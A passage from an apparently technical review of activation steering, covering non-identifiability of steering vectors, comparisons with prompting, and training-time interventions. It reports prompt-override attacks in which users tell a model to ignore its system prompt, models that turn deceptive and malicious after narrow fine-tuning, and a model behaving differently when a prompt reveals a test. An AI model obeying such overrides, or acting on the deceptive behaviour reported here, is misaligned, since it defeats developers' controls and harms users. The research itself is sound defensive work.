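The first-order approximation breaks down at larger steering strengths. For example, if the score is *s* = h₁ + h₂² and the activation starts at (0, 0), the gradient there is (1, 0). The vector (0, 1) is then in the null space, so to first order, steering with (1, 0) and (1, 1) has the same effect. At α = 0.1, the scores are nearly equal, at 0.10 and 0.11, but at α = 3 they are 3 and 12. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove their result only for the linear approximation and leave the exact nonlinear case for future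 work. Ferrando and colleagues steered Gemma with a vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector, which is well outside the range of small changes.

However, nonlinearity alone does not make the vector unique. Requiring one score to match on one prompt at one strength usually still leaves a 2,303-dimensional set of vectors that work, although the set is curved instead of flat. The set shrinks when the same vectors must also produce matching scores at other strengths.

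How much freedom is left in practice depends on the model. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, estimate how many dimensions affect the output of Gemma 2 2B across ordinary text. They use the matrix

Σ = average of *J*ᵀ*J* over prompts

A direction has no effect under Σ only if it is in the null space for every prompt, so Σ is directly relevant to the last row of the table. Sarkar and Deka estimate that about 1,990 of the 2,304 dimensions at layer 12 are active, which would leave few directions with no effect. They reached this estimate indirectly, by counting how many SAE features influence the output as the dictionary grows and then extrapolating a curve. The 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130, with an upper end more than twice the number of dimensions in the layer, and they treat the estimate only as an order of magnitude.

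They also discuss an inner product *u*ᵀΣ*v*, which weights directions by their effect on the output. This would be a better test than the cosine of whether two steering vectors are equivalent. If the difference between the vectors has zero length under this inner product, both have the same first-order effect on every prompt.

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) multiplied together the Jacobians of each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to show how a change at the start affects the final residual stream. The product had an effective rank of about 7 out of 4,096, compared with about 436 for the last layer alone. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) also reports that a small number of directions account for most of the downstream effect of an averaged Jacobian.

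A low effective rank does not mean that there is a large null space, though. Both Sarkar and Deka and Fernando and Guitchounts define it as

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

The singular values σᵢ are the factors by which the matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions. Suppose one of 2,304 directions has a singular value of 10 and the others have 0.1. The effective rank is only about 6.9, but no direction is in the null space. A push along a weak direction has 1% of the effect of an equally long push along the strong one. A low effective rank therefore supports the claim that many vectors have nearly the same effect if they differ only by modest amounts along weak directions, which is weaker than the proof's claim.

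### What the non-identifiability experiments found

Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B at their middle layers for five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They built each vector *v* as a difference in means from 50 pairs of prompts. They compared steering with *v* to steering with *v* + *v*⊥, where *v*⊥ is a random vector of length 1 at right angles to *v*. Classifiers scored the replies to 100 new prompts for the trait. They report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two mean scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and treat values below 0.2 as negligible.

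With ten random vectors per trait, *d* averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. With 50 vectors, *d* was below 0.2 for seven of the ten combinations of model and trait and between 0.24 and 0.29 for the other three. The trait scores also stayed close together at every strength tested, up to α = 3.

These results fit the theory, but the test was easy to pass. The researchers did not scale *v* to length 1. If *v* was ten units long, *v* and *v* + *v*⊥ were nearly the same vector, with a cosine of 0.995. Even a random vector as long as *v* should have little effect on a single score, because in 4,096 dimensions its cosine with the gradient is typically only about 0.016.

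A direction can also be at right angles to *v* without being in the null space. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proposes that the part of a steering vector at right angles to a concept's axis can help or suppress the concept, depending on the input.

A more demanding test compared all the next-token logits, this time with *v*⊥ as long as *v*. Adding *v*⊥ moved the logits by 54% to 105% as much as steering with *v* had moved them, whereas a vector in the null space would not have moved them at all. So two vectors that give the same trait score don't necessarily give the same output.

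Venkatesh and Kurapath read these figures as support for equivalence, because adding *v*⊥ moved the logits only 47% to 73% as far as replacing *v* with a random vector of the same length. But we should expect a ratio below 1 anyway. Replacing *v* removes one effect and adds another, and if the two effects are unrelated, Pythagoras' theorem gives

distance after replacement ≈ √(*a*² + *b*²)

where *a* is the distance that *v* moves the logits and *b* is the further distance that *v*⊥ moves them. For formality in Llama, *a* = 119.1 and *b* = 64.4, which predicts 135.4. The measured distance was 136.6. The ratio is therefore not evidence that *v*⊥ is unusually harmless.

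The researchers also compared two ways of extracting a vector, the difference in means and the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but *d* was never above about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, vectors 123 degrees apart gave similar scores. Quite different vectors may be able to do the same job, but it is also possible that neither vector moved the scores much. A principal component has no natural sign, so the procedure can return either a vector or its opposite. Unless the researchers set the signs, about half of the principal components should have pushed the trait the wrong way, yet none of the ten cases showed a clear difference.

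The least favourable result came from a test on prompts with different topics and genres. For truthfulness and agreeableness, *d* was about 0.7 even on the original kind of prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise increases the standard deviation, which tends to make *d* smaller.

To estimate the size of the null space, they counted the dimensions along which activations vary appreciably over 200 prompts, and found about 60 of 4,096 in Llama and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen. If each prompt contributes one activation, 200 prompts cannot give a count above 199 in any network. The count also describes the activations rather than the Jacobian, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not shown the two null spaces to be the same. A direction along which activations rarely vary can still have a strong effect, like the dormant directions Makelov and colleagues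 described.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) gives more convincing evidence that different vectors can produce the same behaviour. It describes steering vectors for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference. The vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, with a maximum cosine of 0.086. Yet they mostly shifted the model's behaviour along a single axis of agency, rather than controlling the five traits separately.

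*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) finds that refusal vectors obtained by different methods act through functionally similar circuits, and that about 10% of the model's connections are enough to reproduce their effect. If this holds for other behaviours, researchers could learn more about how the model produces a behaviour from the shared circuit than from any one vector that activates it.

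### One direction with four effects

The converse problem is that a single direction can have several unrelated effects. For example, Hewitt's vector steers for four tasks at four strengths. The experiments test the linear representation hypothesis's claims about length and addition, which Chris Olah of Anthropic called "intensity as scaling" and "composition as addition" in July 2024.

The four-task vector is a counterexample to intensity as scaling, the idea that a vector's length represents only intensity. If that were true, changing the vector's strength would produce more or less of the same behaviour. Instead, each of the four strengths steers the model toward one task and not the other three. One task was to write a reply that another language model would judge to be negative in sentiment.

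Some pairs of steering vectors add up to a vector that steers for an unrelated third task. These pairs are counterexamples to the hypothesis that adding two vectors combines their behaviours.

A common kind of neuron can respond to strength in this way. If *r* is the reading along a direction, then

max(0, *r* − 1) − 2 max(0, *r* − 2) + max(0, *r* − 3)

is zero when *r* is below 1, rises to a peak of 1 at *r* = 2, and is zero again above 3. Three neurons are enough to compute this, and others could respond to other ranges. This is only an illustration of how one direction could have several effects, not an explanation of what Hewitt's vector does inside the model.

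To first order, a larger α only scales up the same change in the logits, which would be unlikely to produce four separate tasks. Hewitt's vector therefore probably works in a range where the linear approximation, and the null-space argument that depends on it, no longer hold.

Hewitt ran these experiments on common language models and ordinary steering goals, so they are harder to dismiss than earlier counterexamples from small recurrent networks. But the experiments show only that such vectors exist. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, and that linearity can be an interesting approximation in some contexts. Hewitt criticizes relying on it in safety work, and recommends strong evaluations of each intervention there.

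### Whether learned vectors are natural

Hewitt found the vectors by gradient descent, using an objective that rewarded the desired replies and penalized changes to the model's predictions. One might object that these vectors are unnatural, because gradient descent can find ways of producing the desired output that never occur when the model processes ordinary text. The linear representation hypothesis is about the features that a network uses, so these vectors might not be evidence against it.

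Hewitt sees no reason to think differences in means or SAE features are more natural than learned vectors. Averages of activations in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and it isn't clear what should count as an atomic feature. Hewitt also points out that learned vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. In Hewitt's view, anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define naturalness formally and show that the definition avoids the counterexamples. Hewitt believes this may be possible.

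Some evidence supports the doubts about averages. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) splits vectors made with difference-in-means, a standard method, into several parts with more consistent meanings and distinguishable effects. One vector built from unsafe examples was a mixture that included directions for rejecting requests, and removing those directions changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

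The argument from performance is less persuasive against this objection, because a vector can steer very well even if the network doesn't use it on ordinary inputs.

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering vectors match the features that an SAE associates with a concept. The test covered 950 concepts in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, with four steering methods at five layers. Those features appeared among a vector's top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, not significantly better than chance for any method at any layer. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour but were nearly at right angles to the features for their concepts. Other methods appeared to match better mostly because they picked up features for formatting and syntax.

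This result partly supports both sides. Learned vectors do look unlike the features the SAE found, but the supposedly more natural vectors failed the same test. The comparison also uses SAE features as the standard for what the model represents, a standard Hewitt would dispute.

A useful definition of naturalness has to rest on something researchers can check separately from linear behavior, since calling a direction natural only if it behaves linearly would make the hypothesis true by definition. The most obvious candidate is the activations that ordinary inputs produce. Muratore and Mathis point out that using a linear subspace lets them compare the size of an edit with the changes that result from swapping activations between real prompts.

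Someone could make a similar comparison for Hewitt's vector. If ordinary text produced readings near only one of the four strengths, we would learn little from the other three effects about what the direction does in normal use. But it would be hard to call the vector unnatural if the readings fell near all four and the same behaviours came with them.

To rule out false matches like the parasite maps, the definition would have to require more than realistic size. The same direction would have to carry the concept and change the output, both on ordinary inputs and on kinds of input not used to find it. The definition would also need controls that should fail, such as the untrained networks that Sutter and colleagues used. Shukla proposes one such control, which counts a match between a vector and a concept's features only if the match exceeds a calibrated chance level.

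Until there is such a definition, a claim that a vector represents something needs evidence besides the behaviour the vector produces. Ferrando and colleagues have some for the Gemma direction for unknown names. They chose it because it was active on unknown names in ordinary text, and they traced its effect to the model attending less to the name. Many vectors might cause refusals, but fewer would also have these two properties.

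A developer who only wants to change the model's behaviour doesn't need a unique steering vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe the limitation they found as "representational, not functional", and a vector that makes replies more polite is just as useful if other vectors would do the same. Having several to choose from can even help, because vectors with the same politeness score may do different amounts of damage to the model's other abilities. The developer still has to measure that damage for the vector they plan to use.

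## Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

Developers can usually ask for a behaviour in the prompt or train the model to show it, so experiments that compare steering only with the unmodified model don't help them decide whether to steer. In the studies described so far that included prompting, Galeone and colleagues' code-fence vector only matched an instruction, while steering beat prompting in the robot tests.

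Prompting needs a description of the behaviour but no access to the model's internals. Fine-tuning needs examples and access to the weights, while steering usually needs examples and access to the activations every time the model runs. A fair comparison gives each method the same target, the same scoring and a similar amount of tuning effort.

Prompting and steering both work by changing a model's activations. When the prompt includes "Answer in lowercase", attention heads carry information about that instruction to later tokens. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) treat prompting as a form of activation steering and note that existing steering methods often do worse than prompts. The model recomputes the effect of an instruction at every token, whereas most steering methods add the same vector each time.

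### Getting a model to mention yoga

Bhalla and colleagues compared interpretability tools with prompting on a deliberately easy task. The model had to mention one of ten topics, such as yoga, chess or San Francisco, while continuing one of 210 open-ended prompts. An intervention succeeded if the topic appeared within 30 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B rated the coherence of each text, and its ratings correlated fairly well with those of human readers (0.71 to 0.94).

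Their scheme translates an activation *x* into features *z*, and then translates the edited features *z*′ back:

*z* = σ(*xD*), *x̂*′ = *z*′*D*⁻¹

For the logit lens, *D* is the model's output matrix, so each feature is a token. This matrix has no exact inverse, so the researchers used a pseudoinverse, the nearest substitute. They also tested the tuned lens, which adds a trained linear transformation to the logit lens. For an SAE, the encoder replaces *D* and the decoder replaces its inverse. To strengthen a feature, the researchers set it to a multiple of the largest value in *z*. With probes and steering vectors, they added the vector to the activation.

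Prompting gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the interpretability tools. Among those tools, the two lenses generally did best. They produced the topic about 50% and 60% of the time while keeping average coherence within one point of the unmodified model's. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed much larger changes to the activations. The probes had classified test sentences with 100% accuracy for every topic and model, so this is another case where a method detected something almost perfectly but controlled it less well.

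The test suits the lenses particularly well because they raise the score of a chosen token, and the researchers then check whether that word appears. The lenses are less useful for a request such as "write in French", which no single token expresses. Bhalla and colleagues could not apply the logit lens to French, and prompting's lead was especially large on that task. For religious language, they raised the scores of ten tokens, including "Christ" and "holy". This sometimes produced plausible text, but other methods often produced repetition or nonsense, such as a claim that the piano is a "Christian Muslim".

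The lens edits were nearly at right angles to the SAE edits, even for topics where both worked. We would expect this if many different vectors can produce the same behaviour.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (2025) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with 500 concepts at each of four layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts are text labels for SAE features, such as "terms related to apple trees". The model has to follow an ordinary instruction while including the concept in its reply. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives an example of the prompting baseline. The researcher inserts a request to mention programming constructs and data structures, even if they are irrelevant, before the question "How can I make a cake?"

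Another language model scores each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, but a reply with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0. A model that talks about apple trees but ignores the question therefore gets 0. For each concept, the researchers use ten new instructions, five to choose the steering strength and five for the test.

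| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

LoReFT is a lightweight fine-tuning method that learns an edit to the model's activations without changing its weights. ReFT-r1, which *AxBench* introduced, learns one direction per concept from examples.

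*AxBench* concludes that steering is "far behind" prompting and fine-tuning. That is fair for difference-in-means and SAE features, which scored less than a third as much as prompting on the 9B model. But on the 2B model, LoReFT matched prompting, and ReFT-r1 came close at layer 10. Even on the 9B model, prompting scored only a little over half the maximum.

The way the researchers chose the concepts put SAEs at a particular disadvantage. Some feature labels are wrong, like those Ronge and colleagues found, and the judge checks for what the label describes even if the feature does something else. Bhalla and colleagues blame the same problem for the weak SAE results in their test.

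### Choosing features by their effects

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that the poor SAE scores came partly from steering with the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely. One input feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary". Steering with it at moderate strength had no clear effect, and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, as if "primary" had been the previous word. Steering with an output feature for hair in layer 22 produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

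Their test for output features takes one run of the model. They give it the words "In my experience," turn the feature up, and look at the 20 tokens that the logit lens associates with it. For the highest-ranked of these, they calculate

(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

and subtract the value without steering. Most features in the early layers of Gemma 2 were input features, and output features appeared mainly in the last third of the network. Few features were both. A threshold of only 0.01 removed about 60% of the features.

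When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, the average *AxBench* score on the 9B model was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. These are roughly three times the original SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140, but filtering accounts for only part of the improvement. When they repeated the original test without the filter, they got 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

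The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the test. A developer who wanted one of those concepts would need another method. Even the filtered features scored only about half as high as prompting.

Later work supports the point that a feature's activity is a poor guide to its effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour does not give the best steering. Checking a feature's effect on the output doesn't guarantee that steering will work either. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first discards features that barely change the output, then measures how strongly it has to turn up the rest. In a 9B model, 2.7% of the remaining features in layer 20 did not respond within the range of strengths tested, compared with 46% in layer 36. So steering in late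 layers can require turning features up much more, even though output features are more common there.

### Training the vector for the job

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, kept the operation of adding a vector and changed how they obtained it. For each concept they used 72 instructions, each with an ordinary reply and a reply that contains the concept. They then trained the vector so that, when it is active, this difference becomes as large as possible:

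Δ = β × (log-probability per token of the reply with the concept) − (log-probability per token of the ordinary reply)

The weight β is larger when the unmodified model assigns a low probability to the reply with the concept. A second term rewards a preference for the reply without the concept when the researchers remove the direction from the activations, so the same vector can also suppress the concept.

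An earlier training method, BiPO, encouraged the steered model to stay close to the original. Wu and colleagues argue that this is a mistake when the goal is unusual. A model would hardly ever mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming, so a method that makes it do so must move it far from its normal behaviour. BiPO's vectors scored about 0.2 on these tests.

The new vectors scored 0.756 and 0.606 at the two layers of the 2B model and 0.892 and 0.624 at the two layers of the 9B model. They beat prompting at one of the four layers. Wu and colleagues also tested larger models, with 100 concepts and longer replies. Prompting outscored the vectors on both, by 1.486 to 1.230 on Gemma 3 12B and by 1.547 to 1.269 on Gemma 3 27B.

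At layer 20 of the 9B model, the score rose from 0.322 to 0.892 although the intervention had almost the same form. Most of the shortfall in the original comparison must therefore have come from how researchers estimated the vector, rather than from a limit on what adding a vector can do. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) also suggests this. It compares a trained shift of the activations with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that learns a small correction to the weights. On the 500 concepts for Gemma 2 2B, the shift scored 0.867 and LoRA 0.914. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, likewise report that subtle changes to how researchers extract the vector can make concepts that seem impossible to steer fully steerable.

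This is encouraging for steering but less so for the idea that understanding a network lets us control it. Wu and colleagues' method starts from examples of the desired output rather than from a finding about how the model represents a concept. It uses gradient descent, much as fine-tuning does, but adjusts far fewer numbers. The methods that rely more on a description of the network, such as SAE features chosen by their labels, did worst.

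### RealControlBench

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on tasks closer to ordinary use than mentioning apple trees in an answer about cake. It compared the unmodified model and prompting with up to six internal methods on Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The internal methods include the difference in means, two kinds of principal component, the weights of a linear probe, changes to selected attention heads and, on Gemma, SAE features.

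Each cell of the table gives the percentage for prompting, followed by the percentage for the best internal method. The best method varies by cell, so a developer who had to pick one in advance could expect a lower percentage than the second figure.

| Test | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a format instruction | 95.6 / 39.3 | 90.9 / 28.0 | 89.9 / 34.0 |
| First decision about using a tool | 40.5 / 42.0 | 41.0 / 29.2 | 65.7 / 46.3 |
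| Correct decision and follow-up call | 24.5 / 18.3 | 20.8 / 4.0 | 45.3 / 26.5 |
| Tool use over several turns | 9.5 / 10.5 | 4.7 / 7.0 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| MATH500 problems | 79.3 / 84.3 | 52.1 / 51.8 | 47.9 / 51.1 |
| Classifying actions as safe or unsafe | 46.9 / 48.3 | 51.1 / 46.1 | 48.9 / 51.1 |

Cai and colleagues built a steering vector for each of five format instructions: write in lowercase, use one sentence, use no commas, end with a question, and end with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!" To build each vector, they ran 1,014 questions with and without the instruction and compared the activations. They then gave the steered model 1,014 other questions without any instruction.

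Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* that vectors built this way can make models keep to constraints such as an output format. Cai and colleagues' results agree, since the best vectors raised Qwen's score from 3.2% to 39.3%. That is a large effect compared with no steering, but well under half the effect of the instruction the vector is supposed to replace.

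Steering worked best for lowercase, but every internal method scored 0% on the fixed closing sentence, on every model. A likely reason is that lowercase applies to every token in the same way, so adding the same vector throughout the answer can help. The closing sentence requires particular words in a particular order, and only once the answer is complete. A vector that makes "Hope" more likely at the end also makes it more likely in the middle. The prompted model can keep track of where it is in the reply and follow the instruction at the end.

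Cai and colleagues tested tool use by requiring the model to call a tool, ask for missing information, or say that no suitable tool was available. They then supplied whatever was missing and checked whether the model made the right call. On Qwen, one method made the correct first decision slightly more often than prompting (42.0% against 40.5%), but fewer of its cases ended with a successful call (16.3% against 24.5%).

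In conversations over several turns, the best internal method came out ahead on all three models. Out of 600 conversations, it led by 63 successes to 57 on Qwen, 7 to 6 on Gemma, and 42 to 28 on Llama. The leads on Qwen and Gemma could easily be due to chance, especially since the method was picked as the best of five or six. The lead on Llama is more suggestive, but the steered Llama still failed in 93% of conversations, so no developer could rely on it.

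The researchers built vectors from 160 problems in MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, by contrasting GPT-5.1's correct solutions with the smaller model's own attempts. They chose the settings on another 60 problems and tested on the remaining 280. Qwen solved 236 of these with the best vector, 228 unmodified and 222 with prompting. The gain on Gemma was two problems.

They then used the same vectors on two other contests without retuning them. The most striking result was on AIME 2024, a hard high-school competition, where Qwen's score rose from 10% to 26.67%. The contest has only 30 problems, so Qwen went from 3 correct answers to 8. If chance alone decided how these 11 correct answers were split between the two runs, one run or the other would get at least 8 of them about 18% of the time. The prompted model solved 6, the same vector made no difference on the other contest,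 and on Llama the same method lowered the AIME score from 2 problems to 1. The result justifies a larger test, but it isn't good evidence that steering improves mathematical reasoning in general.

**Shortening the reasoning.** Another set of vectors was meant to make the model reason more briefly without losing accuracy.

| Model and method | Change in length | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, unmodified | – | 80.6% |
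| Qwen, prompting | −41.5% | 77.0% |
| Qwen, difference in means | −3.2% | 81.8% |
| Llama, unmodified | – | 50.6% |
| Llama, prompting | −29.6% | 47.2% |
| Llama, probe weights | −22.8% | 33.8% |

On Qwen and Gemma, no internal method shortened the reasoning by more than about 3%. On Llama, the probe's direction did shorten it, but prompting shortened it more and led to far fewer wrong answers. The direction may have cut reasoning that the model needed.

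**Recognising unsafe actions.** Here a model had to say whether the next command in a computer task was safe. The best internal method beat prompting on Qwen and Gemma by about two percentage points or less of a difference that hardly matters at this level, because someone who answered by tossing a coin would expect to get 50% right. (Cai and colleagues count replies without a valid answer as wrong, which may explain some of the low scores.)

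### How specific the request is

The results for format instructions suggest that steering handles some targets better because they are less specific. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested this directly with a benchmark called SteerEval. It covers personality, sentiment and features of language, each at three levels:

| Level | Personality | Sentiment | Language |
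|---|---|---|---|
| 1: what to express | Autonomy | Enthusiasm | Redundancy |
| 2: how to express it | Describe choices as one's own | Use celebratory emphasis | Paraphrase at once |
| 3: exact wording | Include "self-authored" | Include "hooray" | Include "(i.e.," |

There are eight concepts for each combination of area and level, with 70 training questions and 30 test questions per concept. A language model scores each reply from 0 to 4 for concept, instruction and fluency, and the overall score is again the harmonic mean. These are the averages over the three areas for Gemma 2 9B:

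| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompting | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference in means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Vector trained with Wu and colleagues' method | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

At the first level, both kinds of vector were as good as prompting. Most of the drop in the vectors' scores comes at the third level, although Xu and colleagues describe a steady decline as the request becomes more specific. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the difference in means scored no worse at the second level than at the first, then fell below 0.2 at the third. The trained vectors fell to about 1.0. Prompting stayed between 2.7 and 3.1 at the third level on all three models.

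Steering can produce specific words. Bhalla and colleagues got models to write "yoga" by steering with the logit lens, and Galeone and colleagues' code-fence vector changed a single token in every answer. Both relied on the model's output matrix. SteerEval's vectors instead come from pairs of answers that are nearly identical except for the words that carry the concept. At the third level, that may be one word in a long answer, which may barely change the average activation. The trained vector did much better than the difference in means with the same data, which also suggests that part of the problem is how researchers obtain the vector.

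Besides raising the score of a word such as "Hooray", a developer wants the word to appear once, somewhere it makes sense. Xu and colleagues found that increasing the strength at the third level often damaged the rest of the reply without producing the required wording.

### What these comparisons can show

All of the benchmarks favour prompting in that almost every target is easy to put into words. The concepts in *AxBench* start out as written descriptions, and Cai and colleagues' format constraints are instructions. Models have had extensive training in following such requests. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* also notes that *AxBench* is narrow. About 20% of its concepts concern programming and the web, and none is a language, a writing system or an output format.

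Mathematics is an exception, because nobody knows what sentence to add to a prompt to make a model better at it. Prompting lowered the MATH500 score on two of the three models, while the best internal method raised it slightly on all three. This fits the idea that prompting outperforms internal methods mainly when the developer can describe the desired behaviour. However, the steering vectors drew on 160 problems with correct solutions from a much stronger model. Cai and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on the same solutions, so we don't know whether fine-tuning would have worked better.

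The results also depend on which steering methods are tested. The internal methods in RealControlBench all use fixed directions, and none uses a vector trained to produce the desired replies, the method that did best in SteerEval. Cai and colleagues mention newer methods that steer only on certain inputs or adjust the activations in several steps, but don't test them. Steering beat prompting in the robot experiments, which used a change that adapted to each input. A benchmark average can also hide large differences between inputs, which Braun and others have found to be common.

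Finally, the benchmarks here use small models, with at most 9 billion parameters except in Wu and colleagues' tests on Gemma 3. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), another recent comparison of several methods, also uses Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which are popular partly because Google has published good SAEs for them. We can't assume that the gap would be the same in a much larger model. Prompting probably works better when a model is better at following instructions, but that same ability can make the model easier for other people to redirect.

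### When a prompt is not enough

A supporter of steering could accept all these results and still argue that prompting is the wrong comparison, because steering would matter most where a developer can't use a prompt or where the model may react to the prompt itself. A base model such as GPT-2 Small doesn't reliably follow instructions, so Bhalla and colleagues had no prompting baseline for it. When a researcher tells a model to behave as though nobody is testing it, the instruction is itself evidence of a test. A user can also tell a model to ignore the developer's instructions.

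The best evidence for this reply comes from tests in which users try to override the developer. Wu and colleagues first tested whether their vectors could suppress a concept when the user's request tended to bring it up. Prompting worked better than the vectors on all four models. They then wrote requests that told the model to ignore its system prompt, and used 20 rules that a program could check. The scores, out of 2, again combine how well the model kept to the rule, how fluent its response was, and how well it followed the rest of the request.

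| Method | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule placed before the user's request | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Rule placed after the user's request | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.870 | 0.734 |

The ranking reversed by a wide margin. Prompting also did worse on the larger model than on the smaller one. Wu and colleagues explain that models that follow instructions better are also better at following an instruction to ignore earlier ones. The user's text can still influence a steered model but can't remove the steering vector.

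The advantage did depend on the setting. On Gemma 2 9B, the vector scored 0.952 at layer 20 but only 0.518 at layer 31, which is slightly below the 0.561 for a rule placed before the request. In another attack, the user's message contained many examples of replies that broke the rule. On Gemma 3 12B, the vector then did much better than a rule placed at the start, but about as well as one placed at the end. (A rule at the end has a drawback of its own, because the model is prone to reveal it.)

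In a related experiment, *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gives a model a system prompt and a user request that conflict, and finds a direction that can shift which one the model obeys. In one example, the unsteered model followed the user and replied in JSON. Steering one way made it do so more emphatically, and steering the opposite way could make it follow the system prompt. Strong steering sometimes distorted the content. In one case, instead of answering the question, the model told the user what they had "long since stopped" doing.

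None of these benchmarks tests the case in which a model behaves differently because a prompt reveals what the researcher wants. Cai and colleagues' format test comes closest, because the steered model sees only the user's question. It suggests that a fixed vector can reproduce part of an instruction's effect without the instruction. If a prompt is unavailable, the increase from 3.2% to 39.3% is useful, although 39.3% is still far from reliable.

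Fine-tuning is still an option even if prompting is ruled out. Anyone who can change a model's activations can usually change its weights too, and a user can't undo a weight change with a clever message. Wu and colleagues used only steering vectors in their suppression and attack tests, so we don't know whether a fine-tuned model would have resisted the attacks just as well.

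## Interventions on representations during training

Developers can steer a model's activations during fine-tuning, then release the trained weights without the intervention. This gives them stronger control than steering a finished model, because it shapes what the model learns and nobody has to apply it each time the model is used. It also makes mistakes harder to reverse, because there is no steering vector to switch off.

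Many of the experiments concern emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also became malicious in conversations unrelated to code. The training examples fit both a narrow lesson, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "be an assistant that deceives users". These experiments test whether a developer can teach a model the narrow lesson without the broad one.

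### Removing a concept while the model learns

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, has three steps:

1. Find the directions in activation space that stand for the unwanted concept.
2. Fine-tune the model on the task, but remove the part of each activation that lies along these directions before the later layers receive it.
3. Stop removing it when training ends.

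If the columns of a matrix *R* are perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions, the second step replaces *h* with

*h′* = *h* − *RR*ᵀ*h*

This is ordinary ablation, extended to several directions at once, but here the weights change while it is in place. Training adjusts them using the gradient of the loss *L*. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the earlier layers is

∂*L*/∂*h* = (*I* − *RR*ᵀ) ∂*L*/∂*h′*

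where *I* is the identity matrix. This gradient has no component along the removed directions. The later layers can't learn to use the concept, since they never receive it, and the earlier layers get no signal from this point to produce more of it. The model has to fit the examples in some other way, and the developer hopes that this will be the narrow lesson.

A small test in *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) compared ablation after training with ablation during training. The model produced an unwanted pattern 88% of the time, and setting four related SAE features to zero at inference did not change that rate. Fine-tuning with those features set to zero reduced it to 0%, with a modest loss on a coding test. The extra training may itself account for part of the difference.

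*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) applies a similar method to ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text, and includes a useful control. The researchers blocked chosen SAE features while fine-tuning the model. Blocking features for artefacts in the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse, so the effect depended on which concepts they blocked and not only on how many.

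In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested CAFT more broadly, in nine setups where the training data showed one wanted trait and one unwanted trait. In one setup, the data were dangerous recommendations about extreme sports, translated into French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. Averaged over the nine setups, CAFT gave a worse trade-off between the two traits than preventative steering, which adds a direction instead of removing one. However, the confidence intervals were wide, and the researchers were comparing both methods with a new one of their own.

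### Adding the trait to stop the model learning it

Preventative steering comes from Chen and colleagues' 2025 work on persona vectors. A persona vector is a difference-in-means vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy. Counterintuitively, the developer adds this vector during training to stop the model from acquiring the trait.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, studied the method in detail, mainly for an "evil" trait in Qwen2.5 7B:

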